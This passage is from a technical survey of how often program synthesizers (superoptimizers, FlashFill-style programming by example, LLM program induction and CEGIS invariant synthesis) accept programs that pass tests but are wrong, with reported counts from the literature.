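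The always-zero program is useless, but the search has almost no way to leave it. Synthesis timed out on three of the 25 bit-manipulation tasks, this one and two others with the same problem. On all three, the optimization phase, which starts from the target, still produced code about as fast as the compilers' output. These near misses kept synthesis from finding a correct program, but they didn't produce a wrong one, because a candidate with even one wrong bit per test doesn't reach the solver.

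### Strata's two-program check

Heule, Schkufza and colleagues (2016) used STOKE for a harder job, learning formulas for what machine instructions do. An equivalence checker needs such a formula for every instruction, and people had written them by hand. The details are easy to get wrong. For example, on a 64-bit Intel-style processor, adding to the lower 32 bits of a register sets the upper 32 bits to zero, but adding to the lower 16 bits leaves the other bits unchanged. Their system, Strata, learns the formulas by observing how instructions behave. Their conference slides give the counts that the STOKE paper lacks.

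It begins with 51 instructions and 11 templates for helper operations whose meaning people have specified. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For an instruction without a formula, STOKE searches for a program, built from known instructions, that matches the instruction's behavior on the tests.
2. Strata combines the known formulas into one formula for that program, which becomes a candidate description of the instruction.
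3. STOKE searches for a second program that passes the same tests.
4. A solver compares the formulas of the two programs over all inputs.
5. If the formulas agree, confidence in both rises. If the solver finds an input on which they differ, Strata adds it to the tests and removes whichever program is wrong.

The instruction has no formula, so the solver can only compare two programs that have both passed the tests. If the programs differ, at least one is wrong. They could also agree because they share the same mistake, though two separate searches would have to make it. Once Strata has learned an instruction, later searches can use it as a building block.

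The solver made 7,075 such comparisons:

| Verdict | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two programs are equivalent | 6,669 | 94.3% |
| Neither proved nor refuted; the program starts a new class | 356 | 5.0% |
| Counterexample found | 50 | 0.7% |

The 356 cases are not known to be errors. Heule and colleagues describe three possible solver outcomes, and these cases fall under the third, which gives no information about equivalence. When this happens, Strata keeps the new program in a separate group, or *equivalence class*, instead of discarding it. Only three comparisons timed out. The others probably failed because some formulas treat difficult operations as unknown functions, as STOKE does with 64-bit multiplication, so the solver can't determine whether an apparent difference is real.

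The refutation rate is therefore 0.7 percent if all 356 undecided pairs were equivalent, and 5.7 percent if none were. Both figures are low for a search that proposes random edits. Strata's tests probably helped, because Heule and colleagues used values that often expose faults as well as random inputs. These values included powers of two, which the "always no" program gets wrong, along with 0, 1, −1, infinity, and the code that marks an invalid floating-point result.

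An independent comparison supports the low figure. STOKE already had handwritten formulas for about 1,432 of the 1,795 instruction variants that Strata covered. The solver proved 1,378 pairs equivalent automatically, and four more after Heule and colleagues added the rule that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order. The remaining 50 pairs differed, and *Stratified synthesis* (2016), the paper on Strata, attributes every difference to an error in the handwritten formula. (The solver also found 50 counterexamples during learning, but the matching number is a coincidence.) Some of the formulas available for STOKE's proofs therefore described the processor incorrectly.

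The Stanford thesis *Guided randomized search over programs for synthesis and program optimization* goes further and describes the learned specification as free of errors. About a fifth of the variants had no handwritten formula to compare against, so the evidence for those is that Strata's own programs agreed with each other. Still, finding no error in more than 1,400 comparisons is strong evidence that few wrong programs passed both the tests and the cross-check.

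### Two optimizers for Linux kernel code

The Linux kernel can run small programs, written in a bytecode called eBPF, to filter network packets or monitor the system. A safety checker in the kernel must approve each program before it runs, and it limits program size, so shorter code is useful. In *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing*, Xu, Wong and colleagues (2021) describe K2, a superoptimizer that adapts STOKE's method to this bytecode. On 19 programs, K2 cut the number of instructions by 6 to 26 percent.

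K2 can measure error by numerical distance as well as by the number of wrong bits. The numbers 7 and 8 differ by one but have four different bits (0111 and 1000), so counting bits gives a poor signal for a packet counter that is off by one. Xu and colleagues write that they needed many tests to reject complex programs that were "almost correct", which suggests that incorrect programs that passed the tests were a bigger problem for K2 than for STOKE.

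K2 has two ways of scoring a program that passes every test but fails the equivalence proof. The first gives the program an error cost of zero, the same as a correct program's, until K2 adds the counterexample to the tests. The second adds a penalty for every test the program passed, so its error cost is immediately higher than a correct program's. K2 runs searches with both versions in parallel and returns only programs that the solver has proved equivalent to the original.

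To keep proofs fast, K2 usually checks a short window of instructions instead of the whole program, along with other simplifications. One program took over 24 hours to check without these measures and under 7 milliseconds with them. K2 also stores past verdicts in a cache, and calls the solver only for programs that differ from earlier ones after it removes instructions with no effect. The counts that Xu and colleagues report for seven programs imply the following:

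| Program | Proposals | Passed all tests | Share of proposals | Sent to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xdp_exception | 1,000,000 | 14,470 | 1.4% | 991 |
| xdp_redirect_err | 1,500,000 | 35,072 | 2.3% | 2,366 |
| xdp_devmap_xmit | 4,000,000 | 31,833 | 0.8% | 1,276 |
| xdp_cpumap_kthread | 4,000,000 | 72,220 | 1.8% | 3,392 |
| xdp_pktcntr | 2,000,000 | 16,552 | 0.8% | 725 |
| from-network | 5,000,000 | 140,686 | 2.8% | 6,181 |
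| recvmsg4 | 5,000,000 | 109,046 | 2.2% | 8,405 |

Xu and colleagues don't divide the solver's verdicts into proofs and refutations, but the cache allows a rough upper limit. If the search proposes a refuted program again, it fails the test added when it was refuted and never reaches the cache. So most of the programs K2 found in the cache should be ones it had already proved equivalent.

They make up about 396,500 of the 419,900 proposals that passed the tests, which leaves at most 23,300 refutations, or 5.6 percent. This limit assumes that every counterexample entered the test set and excluded the program it came from. It also counts each repeat of a correct program separately, so the refutation rate among distinct programs could be far higher.

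*EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces K2's random edits with a systematic search that tries short programs first. It checks the first candidate that passes the tests against the kernel's safety rules, and only then calls the solver. Zhu and colleagues write that this CEGIS loop finds an equivalent program "in a few iterations".

The safety step can reject a program that computes the right result. For example, merging two neighboring 8-bit writes into a single 16-bit write preserves the result, but the kernel rejects it if the address isn't suitably aligned. A count of "candidates rejected after testing" in an eBPF tool would therefore mix such programs with spurious ones.

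EPSO stores its results as 795 reusable rules and proves equivalence again each time it applies one. The second proof matters because a rule can be right in one program and wrong in another. For example, one rule replaces two 32-bit reads, and the steps that join them, with a single 64-bit read. The original code also leaves one of the two halves in a separate register, but the replacement doesn't, so it is correct only if nothing later reads that register. Tests that compare only the joined value would still pass when the replacement is wrong.

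### Souper's candidates before any test

Souper is a superoptimizer for the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. It enumerates candidate replacements for a fragment of code and uses a solver to check each one. *PrediPrune* (Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the solver's results for 641,758 candidate replacements for 6,534 fragments. Only 53,377 of them, or 8.3 percent, were valid.

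This figure estimates the chance that a proposal is correct before anyone tests it. The counting arguments relied on an assumed value for this chance. The figure is not a 92 percent refutation rate for test-passing programs, because Ishimwe and colleagues describe no test step before the solver, and most of the invalid candidates might have failed the first test.

If 8.3 percent of proposals are correct and the rest are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs, about 73 percent of those that pass 32 random tests will be correct. If the rest are each wrong on half of all inputs, practically every program that passes will be correct. The Souper data records whether a candidate was wrong but not on what share of inputs, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

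*PrediPrune* filters candidates with a small neural network, where other systems use tests. The network compares each candidate with the original fragment, using features such as shared operations and the number of constants, and discards those that look unlikely to be valid. Ishimwe and colleagues chose a cautious setting that kept 99 percent of the valid candidates. It also kept around 60 percent of the invalid ones, more than would survive a single test that exposes half of them. As a result, only about one in ten of the candidates it passed on was valid.

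A classifier can also reject a correct program because it looks unusual, whereas a correct program passes every correctly written test. In one comparison, adding the neural network to an existing filter cut the total time from 363 to 320 hours, but the number of successful optimizations fell from 1,087 to 963.

The solver often timed out. Without any filter, Souper recorded 6,897 timeouts and 1,042 successful optimizations. If a proof is required, the original code stays in place after a timeout. Accepting unproved candidates instead would add some valid optimizations and an unknown number of wrong ones.

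### Why the rates differ so much

The solver refuted 0.7 percent of Strata's comparisons, but in the run recorded by Alur and colleagues it refuted four of the five candidates that passed the tests. Much of the difference comes from when the search stops.

For comparing tools, the number of distinct spurious programs per task is more informative than the refutation rate, which depends on when the search stops. Suppose a search finds two spurious programs and then a correct one. A CEGIS loop stops there, with a refutation rate of 67 percent. A random search that keeps going might propose a thousand more correct variants and finish at 0.2 percent, despite finding the same two spurious programs. EPSO's "few iterations" could therefore mean that the solver refuted most of the candidates it checked for some fragments, even though there were few failures.

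The starting point also affects how many test-passing programs are correct. K2 starts from a compiler's correct output, and many small edits leave that program's behavior unchanged, so a large share of the proposals that pass the tests will be correct. STOKE's synthesis phase lacks this advantage because it starts from random instructions. Souper-style enumeration falls somewhere in between, since it builds candidates from scratch but keeps them short.

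Some functions also give the tests more to compare. A wrong program is unlikely to match a 64-bit product by chance, but it can match a yes-or-no answer half the time or more. K2's window checks reduce this problem by comparing every value that later code will use, including intermediate results, not just the program's final answer.

An equivalence checker can fail to prove two programs equivalent even when they are. If a solver treats multiplication as an unknown function, it can't prove that x × 2 equals x + x, and it may return a "counterexample" in which multiplication gives impossible results. Running both programs on that input would show that they agree. Counting every failed proof as a wrong program will overstate the refutation rate, though leaving out undecided cases, like the 356 in Strata, may understate it.

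Faults in a tool's own code can also distort the count. Xu and colleagues found that mismatches between K2's test interpreter and its formulas were a serious source of bugs until they generated most of both from a single description of each instruction.

None of these rates applies directly to a tool without a solver, because it would have no counterexamples to strengthen its tests. The "always no" program would keep passing for the rest of the search, and a superoptimizer would probably return it, since hardly any program is shorter or faster.

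## Experiments that vary the number of examples

A solver can't check FlashFill's programs, because the user supplies only examples. Researchers have instead experimented with requesting more examples, choosing better among the programs that fit, and asking the user about doubtful cases.

### Storing every consistent program

FlashFill builds every program that fits the examples instead of stopping at the first. Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, write that a typical session can leave up to 10³⁰ such programs. A computer can hold that many only because the programs share most of their parts. The method of storing the shared parts is called *version space algebra*.

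Suppose a program copies part of the input, using one rule for where the copy starts and another for where it ends. If 100 rules fit for each, there are 10,000 possible programs, but the tool stores only the 200 rules and a note that any start rule can go with any end rule. It handles programs that join pieces of text in a similar way. The nine characters of "Mr. Roger" can be split into consecutive pieces in 256 ways, but those pieces come from only 45 different stretches of text. The tool stores the rules for each stretch once and represents each way of splitting the text as a path from one stretch to the next.

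*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wants "Mr." in front of every name in a column and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The M must be a constant, because "Roger" doesn't contain one. The r could be a constant, the first letter of the name in lower case, or the last letter. FlashFill finds over a thousand rules that copy the r from the name, and over ten million programs in all. A program that copies the lower-cased first letter would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon", and one that copies the last letter would produce "Mn. Simon".

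When the user adds a second example, the tool keeps only the programs that fit both, so the second example helps only if some of the wrong programs fail on it. "Simon" → "Mr. Simon" eliminates every program that copies the r from the input, since "Simon" has no r, but "Robert" → "Mr. Robert" would not eliminate the first-letter program.

### From 10⁴² programs to 18

Wang and colleagues use version space algebra to count the remaining programs. Their tool, SynGuar, multiplies the numbers of rules where any choice goes with any other, and adds them where the rules are alternatives. Their worked case takes a string such as "tpJ|AV n0d7 6z" and separates its first four words with commas, giving "tpJ,AV,n0d7,6z". The count falls as random examples arrive:

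| Examples seen | Consistent programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 3 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 8 | 144 |
| 12 | 18 |

After two examples, the tool returned a spurious program that took the first two characters of the input as the first word. That rule fit both examples, whose outputs began with "0E" and with a space followed by "J". On the third example, "tpJ|AV n0d7 6z", the program would return "tp" instead of "tpJ" for the first word. Its rules for the other three words were also wrong. The tool was still returning a wrong program after nine examples, when 144 programs remained.

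Some examples eliminated nothing. The fifth left the count at 304,128, and the ninth and tenth left it at 144.

Even with 18 programs left, the tool can't tell which ones are right. SynGuar therefore applies the sample bound from the counting arguments to those 18 instead of to the whole language. With an error rate of 5 percent and a risk of 2 percent, the number of further examples is

(1/0.05) × (ln 18 + ln 50) = 20 × (2.89 + 3.91) ≈ 136.05,

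which rounds up to 137, for a total of 149. If SynGuar had applied the bound after the first example, it would have asked for 2,018 more. The calculation is valid because the 12 earlier examples fix the set of 18 before SynGuar draws the 137 new ones.

SynGuar also needs a rule for when to stop shrinking the set and start the final check. In this run, it started the check just after the count fell below 50, which is one divided by the permitted risk. Wang and colleagues prove that their stopping rule never requires more than twice as many examples as the best rule of the same kind.

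The figure of 137 may well be too high for this task, because SynGuar counts program texts, and several texts can compute the same function. If all 18 texts computed the same function, the tool could return any of them without another example.

### Few examples against many

Wang and colleagues tested two synthesizers, each with and without SynGuar. They tested the first, built on Microsoft's PROSE framework, on 16 text-processing tasks, such as changing a date format, with 32 runs per task. They tested the second, which builds partial programs and joins them with if-then-else conditions, on 59 tasks from a 2019 synthesis competition, with three runs per task. They counted a program as correct only if it was equivalent to the intended one, and a task as solved only if every run was correct.

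| Synthesizer | Examples | Tasks solved | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE-based | 4 random | 0 of 16 | 176 of 512 (34%) |
| PROSE-based | about 197 on average | 14 of 16 | 481 of 512 (94%) |
| If-then-else | 4 random | 33 of 59 | 121 of 177 (68%) |
| If-then-else | supplied with the task | 36 of 59 | not reported |
| If-then-else | about 357 on average | 53 of 59 | 159 of 177 (90%) |

The comparison with four random examples best isolates the effect of adding examples, because nothing else changed. The score of 0 out of 16 understates how well the unmodified tool did, since about a third of its runs were correct. Still, most of its results were false acceptances, and extra examples removed nearly all of them.

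Adding examples didn't eliminate every incorrect program. On one of the two unsolved PROSE tasks, SynGuar found the intended program in only 7 of 32 runs. Its guarantee allows a program to be wrong on up to 5 percent of inputs. With an allowed error rate of 10 percent, the 16 PROSE tasks needed an average of 107 examples each. At 2 percent, they needed between 200 and 900 each.

A richer language also raised the number of examples needed. The second synthesizer starts with programs that have no conditions and allows one or two only if nothing simpler fits. For one task, SynGuar needed 213 examples to return a program without conditions. It would have needed about 1,300 to return a program with one condition and about 2,400 to return one with two.

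An Excel user may need fewer than 197 examples, because Wang and colleagues used random strings and assumed nothing about which programs people usually want. A real column is more regular, and its owner may not care what the program does to any other text. Nobody would type 197 examples by hand, but a program being reverse-engineered can supply them automatically.

### Choosing by experience

Tools like FlashFill often find the right program from a few examples because they rank the candidates. FlashFill's original ranking preferred the smallest and simplest program. In the "Mr. Roger" task, the r in "Mr." should be a constant. In another of Singh and Gulwani's tasks, which turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", the M should be copied from the input. A general preference for either constants or copying would therefore get one of the two tasks wrong.

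Singh and Gulwani instead trained a ranking function on earlier tasks. It scores each program by a weighted sum of features such as the length of a copied piece, whether its neighbors are constants, and how often people use a given rule. A single letter between two constants is probably a constant, which favors the right program for "Mr. Roger". A capital letter at the start of a word is more likely to be copied.

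The features also help with longer pieces. To extract "Cambridge" from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145", a program could take the third alphabetic word or the text between the first two commas. On the next address, the word program returns "Los" and the comma program returns "Los Angeles". The comma program uses the same delimiter at both ends, a pattern that the ranking function can learn to prefer.

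Singh and Gulwani automatically generated the examples of right and wrong programs needed for training. For each task, they took five input-output pairs and treated a program as right if it fitted all five, and as wrong if it fitted only some. They then adjusted the weights to make a right program, no matter which one, rank first in more cases.

They had 175 tasks from the Excel team and from help forums, and trained on 30 percent of them. On the rest, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 with the old ranking to 1.49. In one split with 123 test tasks, the results were:

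| Result | Simplest program first | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Right after one example | 0 | 91 (74%) |
| Right after at most two | 18 (15%) | 110 (89%) |
| Needed all five examples | 72 (59%) | 4 (3%) |

Choosing the simplest program does poorly here because many short programs that fit a single example are wrong. This doesn't contradict the shortest-first bound, which covers hundreds of random tests. The learned ranking does better because it uses knowledge from outside the examples. Singh and Gulwani say it was pivotal in making FlashFill usable for millions of people.

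But the test was lenient, because a program that fitted the first example had to get only the other four right. A program that is wrong on 10 percent of rows would do that about 66 percent of the time. "Right" in the table therefore means right on five rows. The test tasks also came from the same pool as the training tasks, so the experiment shows that ranking works for common requests but provides little evidence about unusual ones. For those, a ranking based on common habits could favor the wrong program.

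### What users noticed

John Walkenbach, a well-known author of Excel textbooks, called FlashFill "controversial". In a passage that Mayer and colleagues quote, he praised the idea but warned that "it can also lead to lots of bad data". Most of the results would be fine, he wrote, but users might miss the exceptions unless they checked very carefully.

Suppose a program is wrong on 1 percent of the rows in a 5,000-row column, and the user looks at the first 20. If the errors are spread at random, the user will miss all of them about 82 percent of the time, leaving about 50 wrong cells in the spreadsheet. Walkenbach's warning is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of how often this happens.

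Letting users read the program doesn't necessarily help. Microsoft added a similar feature for extracting data from text files to PowerShell, its command-line tool. Expert users complained that they couldn't see what it had learned, so Microsoft added an option to display the top-ranked program. One of them replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

### Asking the user

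Mayer and colleagues built two remedies into FlashProg. One shows the program in plain English and offers up to five alternatives for each part. The other prompts the user with questions based on distinguishing inputs. FlashProg replaces parts of the top-ranked program with alternatives, runs up to ten of the resulting programs on the user's own file, and finds the first place where each gives a different result. The user then says what the tool should extract there. The answer becomes a new example, and the search runs again.

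Mayer and colleagues tested both additions with 29 people, who extracted data from a bank list, a page of search results and a scientific log. Each person did one task with the basic tool, one with the alternatives and one with the questions. The researchers checked 31 values in places where they knew the tool could easily go wrong.

People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic tool (p = 0.01) and took about as long. The evidence that the alternatives reduced errors was weaker (p = 0.06), and only 13 of the 29 people used that panel, while 27 used the questions. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the panel may have helped because people spent more time looking at the screen. More than 50 other people started the study but dropped out before the last task, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

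The questions cover only the file the user has open. If every candidate program gives the same result on this month's file, FlashProg generates no questions, even if next month's file would expose a difference. Participants seem to have sensed this. The questions made them somewhat more confident in the results they could see (p = 0.07), but no more willing to trust the program on other files.

Programmers can do more than answer questions, because they can read the code. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, let them mark parts of a program to keep or remove. One of their tasks was to find the most frequent pair of neighboring letters in a string. In a demonstration, the user starts with a long string whose answer is "bd", and the tool makes a series of wrong proposals:

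1. It takes the last two letters, which happen to be "bd". The user adds "cababc" → "ab".
2. It takes the second and third letters, which are right for both strings. The user adds "bcaaab" → "aa".
3. It ignores the first pair and takes whichever remaining pair comes first in the alphabet. The user adds "xyzzzy" → "zz".

The fourth proposal is correct. This process is a CEGIS loop with a person as the checker, and it works only if that person notices each mistake and thinks of an input that exposes it. 674 programs no longer than the intended one fit the first example, so reaching the correct program depended mostly on well-chosen examples.

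Marking parts of the code spares the user the search for a counterexample. A programmer who sees that "take the last two letters" can't be right simply removes it. In a study with 32 developers, each round of this feedback was faster than writing an example, but people needed more rounds, and the total time didn't improve. The published counts also show how often participants accepted a wrong program:

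| Feedback allowed | Sessions | Programs accepted | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 33 | 32 | 4 (13%) |
| Marking parts only | 27 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Both | 32 | 29 | 5 (17%) |

Developers accepted a wrong program in 15 of 85 cases, although they could read the code and see its intermediate results. Three quarters of the developers were new to Scala, the study's programming language, which may have made mistakes harder to spot. The groups are too small to show that one kind of feedback is safer than another.

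Peleg and colleagues suggest that marking parts of a program led to more errors because people in that group saw the program run on only one example. A new example is also a new test, whereas removing an instruction only narrows the grammar. But examples can't rule out a useless step, such as reversing a list twice, because the program gives the same outputs with or without it. These steps annoyed participants but don't make a program wrong.

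### Language models and the number of examples

A language model writes a few programs, guided by the code it saw in training, rather than storing every program consistent with the examples, so it does both the search and the ranking. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that ready-made models did poorly at programming by example. Further training helped a great deal, provided the test problems resembled the training problems. Singh and Gulwani's ranking also relies on new tasks resembling old ones.

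*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,114 hidden Python functions. For each function, a model started with ten examples and could request more, up to 30 in all. It could also use a testing tool twice to look for an input on which its program and the hidden function differed. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a program that passed for 52.7 percent of the functions. Giving the models each function's name raised o3-mini's rate to 59.5 percent and GPT-4o's from 28.7 to 37.8 percent.

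Current models are much stronger, so those success rates are out of date. The effect of the names is more informative, because a name such as "is_palindrome" rules out many programs that are consistent with ten examples. Wei and colleagues note that no perfect checker exists for this task, so some programs that passed may still be wrong.

With version space algebra, another correct example can never add a wrong program to the set of candidates, but language models have no such guarantee. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models between 0 and 512 examples of a hidden rule. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then leveled off. Llama3 8B, a much smaller model, reached 32.7 percent accuracy but got sharply worse after 128 examples. Extra examples can reduce a weak model's accuracy because nothing forces its answer to agree with all of them. Running the proposed program on every example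 would at least detect any disagreement.

It is less clear whether step-by-step reasoning helps. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models at inferring hidden rules in four games. In CodeARC, however, the three best models were all reasoning models, and the tasks differ too much for these results to settle the question.

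In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that described a rule in words before writing code for it. The system prompted a model for 64 descriptions of a rule that changes one list of numbers into another, condensed them to eight, and wrote programs for each. It received up to ten examples, one at a time, and learned about as fast as people did. Prompting a model for a program directly worked less well.

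When the right description was among the 64 and remained after the condensing, the final program passed the held-out test 95.9 percent of the time. When neither step produced a right description, it still passed 37 percent of the time. In some of these cases, the model may have found the right rule while writing the code, and in others a wrong program may have passed by luck. Each trial had only one held-out example, which is too few to tell the two apart.

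Some methods make better use of the inputs that the user cares about. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) points out that most earlier work assumes enough examples to determine a single program, and it uses the unlabelled test inputs during the search. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use sample inputs to decide what to ask:

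1. A language model writes a set of programs that should fit the examples, and the method discards those that don't.
2. The method runs the rest on a fixed sample of inputs and groups together those that give the same outputs.
3. It asks for the correct output on the input that should best separate the groups, and eliminates every program that gets it wrong.
4. It repeats this until one group holds more than half of the total weight, which depends on how likely the model thinks each program is. It then returns a program from that group.

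They tried this on the CodeARC functions with six fairly small models. Compared with letting the model choose its own questions, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points and used up to 10.5 fewer examples, though it did worse with Ministral-8B. Starting with ten examples instead of one helped all six models. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, improved from 33 to 42 percent accuracy, while the average number of examples it saw, including answers to questions, rose from about 11 to 20.

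Most of the returned programs were still wrong. Some runs never produced a correct program, and others stopped too early because the models were overconfident. The group with more than half of the weight was correct far less often than its weight implied. Chan and Cotterell prove that the method returns a wrong group only if the model initially gave that group a higher probability than the right one and no question ruled it out.

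When the sample has only a few inputs, programs that behave differently end up in the same group, and the method may return an incorrect program that matches the correct one on every sampled input. Chan and Cotterell varied the sample from 2 to 256 inputs. With larger samples, fewer runs settled on the right group, but those that did were more likely to return a correct program.

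## Experiments that widen the grammar in counterexample-guided synthesis

When FlashFill returns the right program, nobody knows how many wrong ones it might have returned instead. But in a CEGIS loop, each spurious candidate adds another round, so researchers can enlarge the grammar and count the rounds to see whether the search proposes more spurious programs. Padhi and colleagues ran this experiment, and they also proved no-free-lunch theorems predicting that a larger grammar must sometimes lead to more spurious programs.

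### Loop invariants

All their tasks involved finding loop invariants. A loop can run any number of times, so a prover can't examine every pass separately. A *loop invariant* is a statement about the program's variables that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, give the three conditions that a useful invariant must meet:

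- It is true for every permitted starting value.
- If it is true and the loop runs once more, it is still true afterwards.
- If it is true and the loop has ended, the result that the programmer wants to prove is also true.

An SMT solver can check each condition with one query, so three queries cover any number of passes through the loop. The synthesized "program" here is the invariant, a formula that is true or false for given values of the variables. Accepting an incorrect invariant would give the user a false proof that the code works.

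### Five tools and six grammars

Padhi and colleagues tested five synthesizers on 180 tasks, 127 of them from a 2018 synthesis competition. The synthesizers search in very different ways. For example, Stoch searches at random, while EUSolver enumerates small expressions and combines them. Each synthesizer attempted every task with each of six grammars and had 30 minutes per attempt. The smallest grammar could express only that two values are equal, and each larger one added operations.

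Richer grammars let the tools solve some new tasks, but every tool also began to fail on tasks it had solved with a smaller grammar. When the grammar gained multiplication by a constant, CVC4 failed on 21 tasks that it had solved with at least one simpler grammar. When the grammar gained multiplication of two variables, LoopInvGen failed on 10 such tasks. For all five tools, the total number of failures fell and then rose as the grammar grew.

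In these experiments, a failure means that the tool didn't find a valid invariant within 30 minutes. With a sound checker, the tool can't return a spurious formula, because any such formula fails at least one of the three conditions. The checker returns a counterexample and the search continues, so too many spurious formulas can make the tool run out of time.

This protection comes from the checker, not the loop. Jha and Seshia point out that CEGIS can also run with a component that looks for counterexamples but can't prove that none exist. In that case, the loop may stop at an incorrect program because the component missed a counterexample.

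### One task, from 19 rounds to 88

The competition task fib_19 shows how a larger grammar can add rounds. Its program starts with whole numbers m and n, where 0 ≤ m ≤ n:

```
x = 0
y = m
while x < n:
    x = x + 1
    if x > m: y = y + 1
```

The goal is to prove that y equals n at the end. With m = 2 and n = 4, x takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 while y takes 2, 2, 2, 3, 4. So y stays at m until x passes it, and then the two rise together. LoopInvGen found this invariant:

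n ≥ y AND y ≥ x AND (y = m OR (x ≥ m AND x ≥ y))

When the loop ends, x is at least n. Since y lies between x and n, it must equal n. The bracketed part is needed to show that each pass keeps y between x and n.

| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = | failed | – |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
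| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | multiplication of two variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | division and remainder | 88 | 68.0 s |

The tool returned the same invariant with the Polyhedra and Peano grammars. That invariant contains only comparisons, so the Intervals grammar could already express it. The extra operations did not help on this task, but they gave the search more ways to fit the examples by accident.

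LoopInvGen builds an invariant by joining smaller formulas. With Polyhedra, round 57 produced the part in brackets above. With Peano, according to Padhi (2020), in *Data-Driven Learning of Invariants and Specifications*, the same round produced this formula:

(x + 1 ≥ n) OR (x + 2 < n) OR ((m − n)(x − y) = 1)

For whole numbers, at least one of the first two parts is true unless x is n − 2, so the formula is true for every other value of x. When x equals n − 2, the formula requires a product of two differences to equal 1, which has no obvious connection to the program. If m = 0 and n = 2, the product is 0 and the formula is false before the first pass. It therefore can't be part of a correct invariant, even though it matches the examples collected by that round.

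### A larger space or more wrong candidates

A richer grammar can slow the search even if it never proposes an additional spurious formula, because there are more expressions to try in each round. To separate the two causes, Padhi and colleagues recorded LoopInvGen's rounds and compared successful runs on the same task with different grammars. The richer grammar was slower in 65 percent of these pairs. Among the slower runs:

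- 67 percent needed the same number of rounds
- 27 percent needed more rounds
- 6 percent needed fewer

Most of the slowdowns therefore came from the larger search space alone, but spurious candidates still mattered in many cases. When the richer grammar needed more rounds, the run also took longer 79 percent of the time.

Together, these percentages imply that the richer grammar needed more rounds in only about 22 percent of all pairs. LoopInvGen tries small expressions first, so it probably never reaches most of the spurious formulas that a larger grammar adds.

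Even in fib_19, where the number of rounds rose sharply, the larger space was probably the main cause of the delay. From Intervals to Peano, the number of rounds rose less than fivefold, but the average time per round rose about 46-fold. The larger space and the extra rounds aren't fully separate causes, since each counterexample adds another example that the formula must fit, which makes the next round harder.

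The comparison leaves out failed runs, because nobody knows how many rounds they would have needed. Those runs may include some of the worst cases of overfitting. Padhi and colleagues also recorded rounds for only one of the five tools, so the 27 percent figure may not hold for a random search such as Stoch.

### Trying smaller grammars first

Their first remedy, PLearn, runs several copies of a synthesizer in parallel, each with a different grammar, and returns the first solution that any copy finds. For a task with the Polyhedra grammar, it runs four copies, one each for Equalities, Intervals, Octagons and Polyhedra. All five tools failed less often with PLearn, and they now tended to fail less as the grammar grew.

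PLearn can safely return the first solution any of its copies finds, because the checker has proved it correct. If the copies only ran tests, a copy whose grammar contained no correct program might finish first with an incorrect program that passed the tests.

Running six copies takes a lot of computation, and the copies repeat much of each other's work. *Hybrid enumeration* gets a similar benefit from a single search. It takes expressions from several grammars in turn, builds each expression only once, and reuses small expressions as parts of larger ones. It estimates the number of expressions of each size as the number of building blocks raised to the power of the size, and tries the group with the smallest estimate first. It therefore tries expressions of size 2 from a grammar with 20 building blocks (20² = 400) before those of size 3 from a grammar with 8 (8³ = 512).

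With the Peano grammar, PLearn typically used about 5.5 times as much total computing time as hybrid enumeration, which took about as long as the original LoopInvGen. On the competition tasks, hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the winning entry, a specially tuned version of LoopInvGen, solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. No competitor had solved the two extra tasks.

The same idea may reduce false acceptance in tools that have no checker. Padhi and colleagues cite work by Inala and Singh on programming by example, in which searching a series of increasingly rich grammars required far fewer examples and found programs that did better on new data.

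### Evolved programs and the solver

*Genetic programming* keeps a population of programs and scores each one by how many tests it passes. It produces new programs by changing a random part of a high-scoring program or swapping parts between two of them. *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (Krawiec, Błądek and Swan, 2017) puts this search inside a CEGIS loop that starts with no tests.

For comparison, Krawiec and colleagues built a version that adds a random test, instead of the counterexample, each time the solver refutes a program. Its final test count is therefore roughly the number of programs the solver refuted. The test set starts empty, so all 1,000 programs in the first generation go to the solver and add about 1,000 tests. Any further tests come from incorrect programs that passed about 1,000 random tests.

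The published averages imply fewer than 80 such refutations per run on eight of the ten tasks that this version solved at least once. For the other two, they imply about 109 for checking whether three numbers form an arithmetic series and 838 for checking whether four numbers are in ascending order. Many of these refuted programs may have been variants of the same mistake.

Both tasks have yes-or-no answers. The random tests used integers from −100 to 100, and only about 0.25 percent of random triples form an arithmetic series, so a program that always answers "no" would pass 1,000 random tests about 8 percent of the time. In the ordering task, a program that errs only by answering "no" when the first two numbers are equal would be wrong on less than 0.1 percent of inputs and pass 1,000 random tests about 43 percent of the time. A solver could refute it with an input such as 5, 5, 6, 7.

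Every version returned only programs that the solver had proved correct, so the choice of tests affected how often the search succeeded, not whether its output was right. The table gives the average share of successful runs across 12 tasks, using the standard way of selecting programs:

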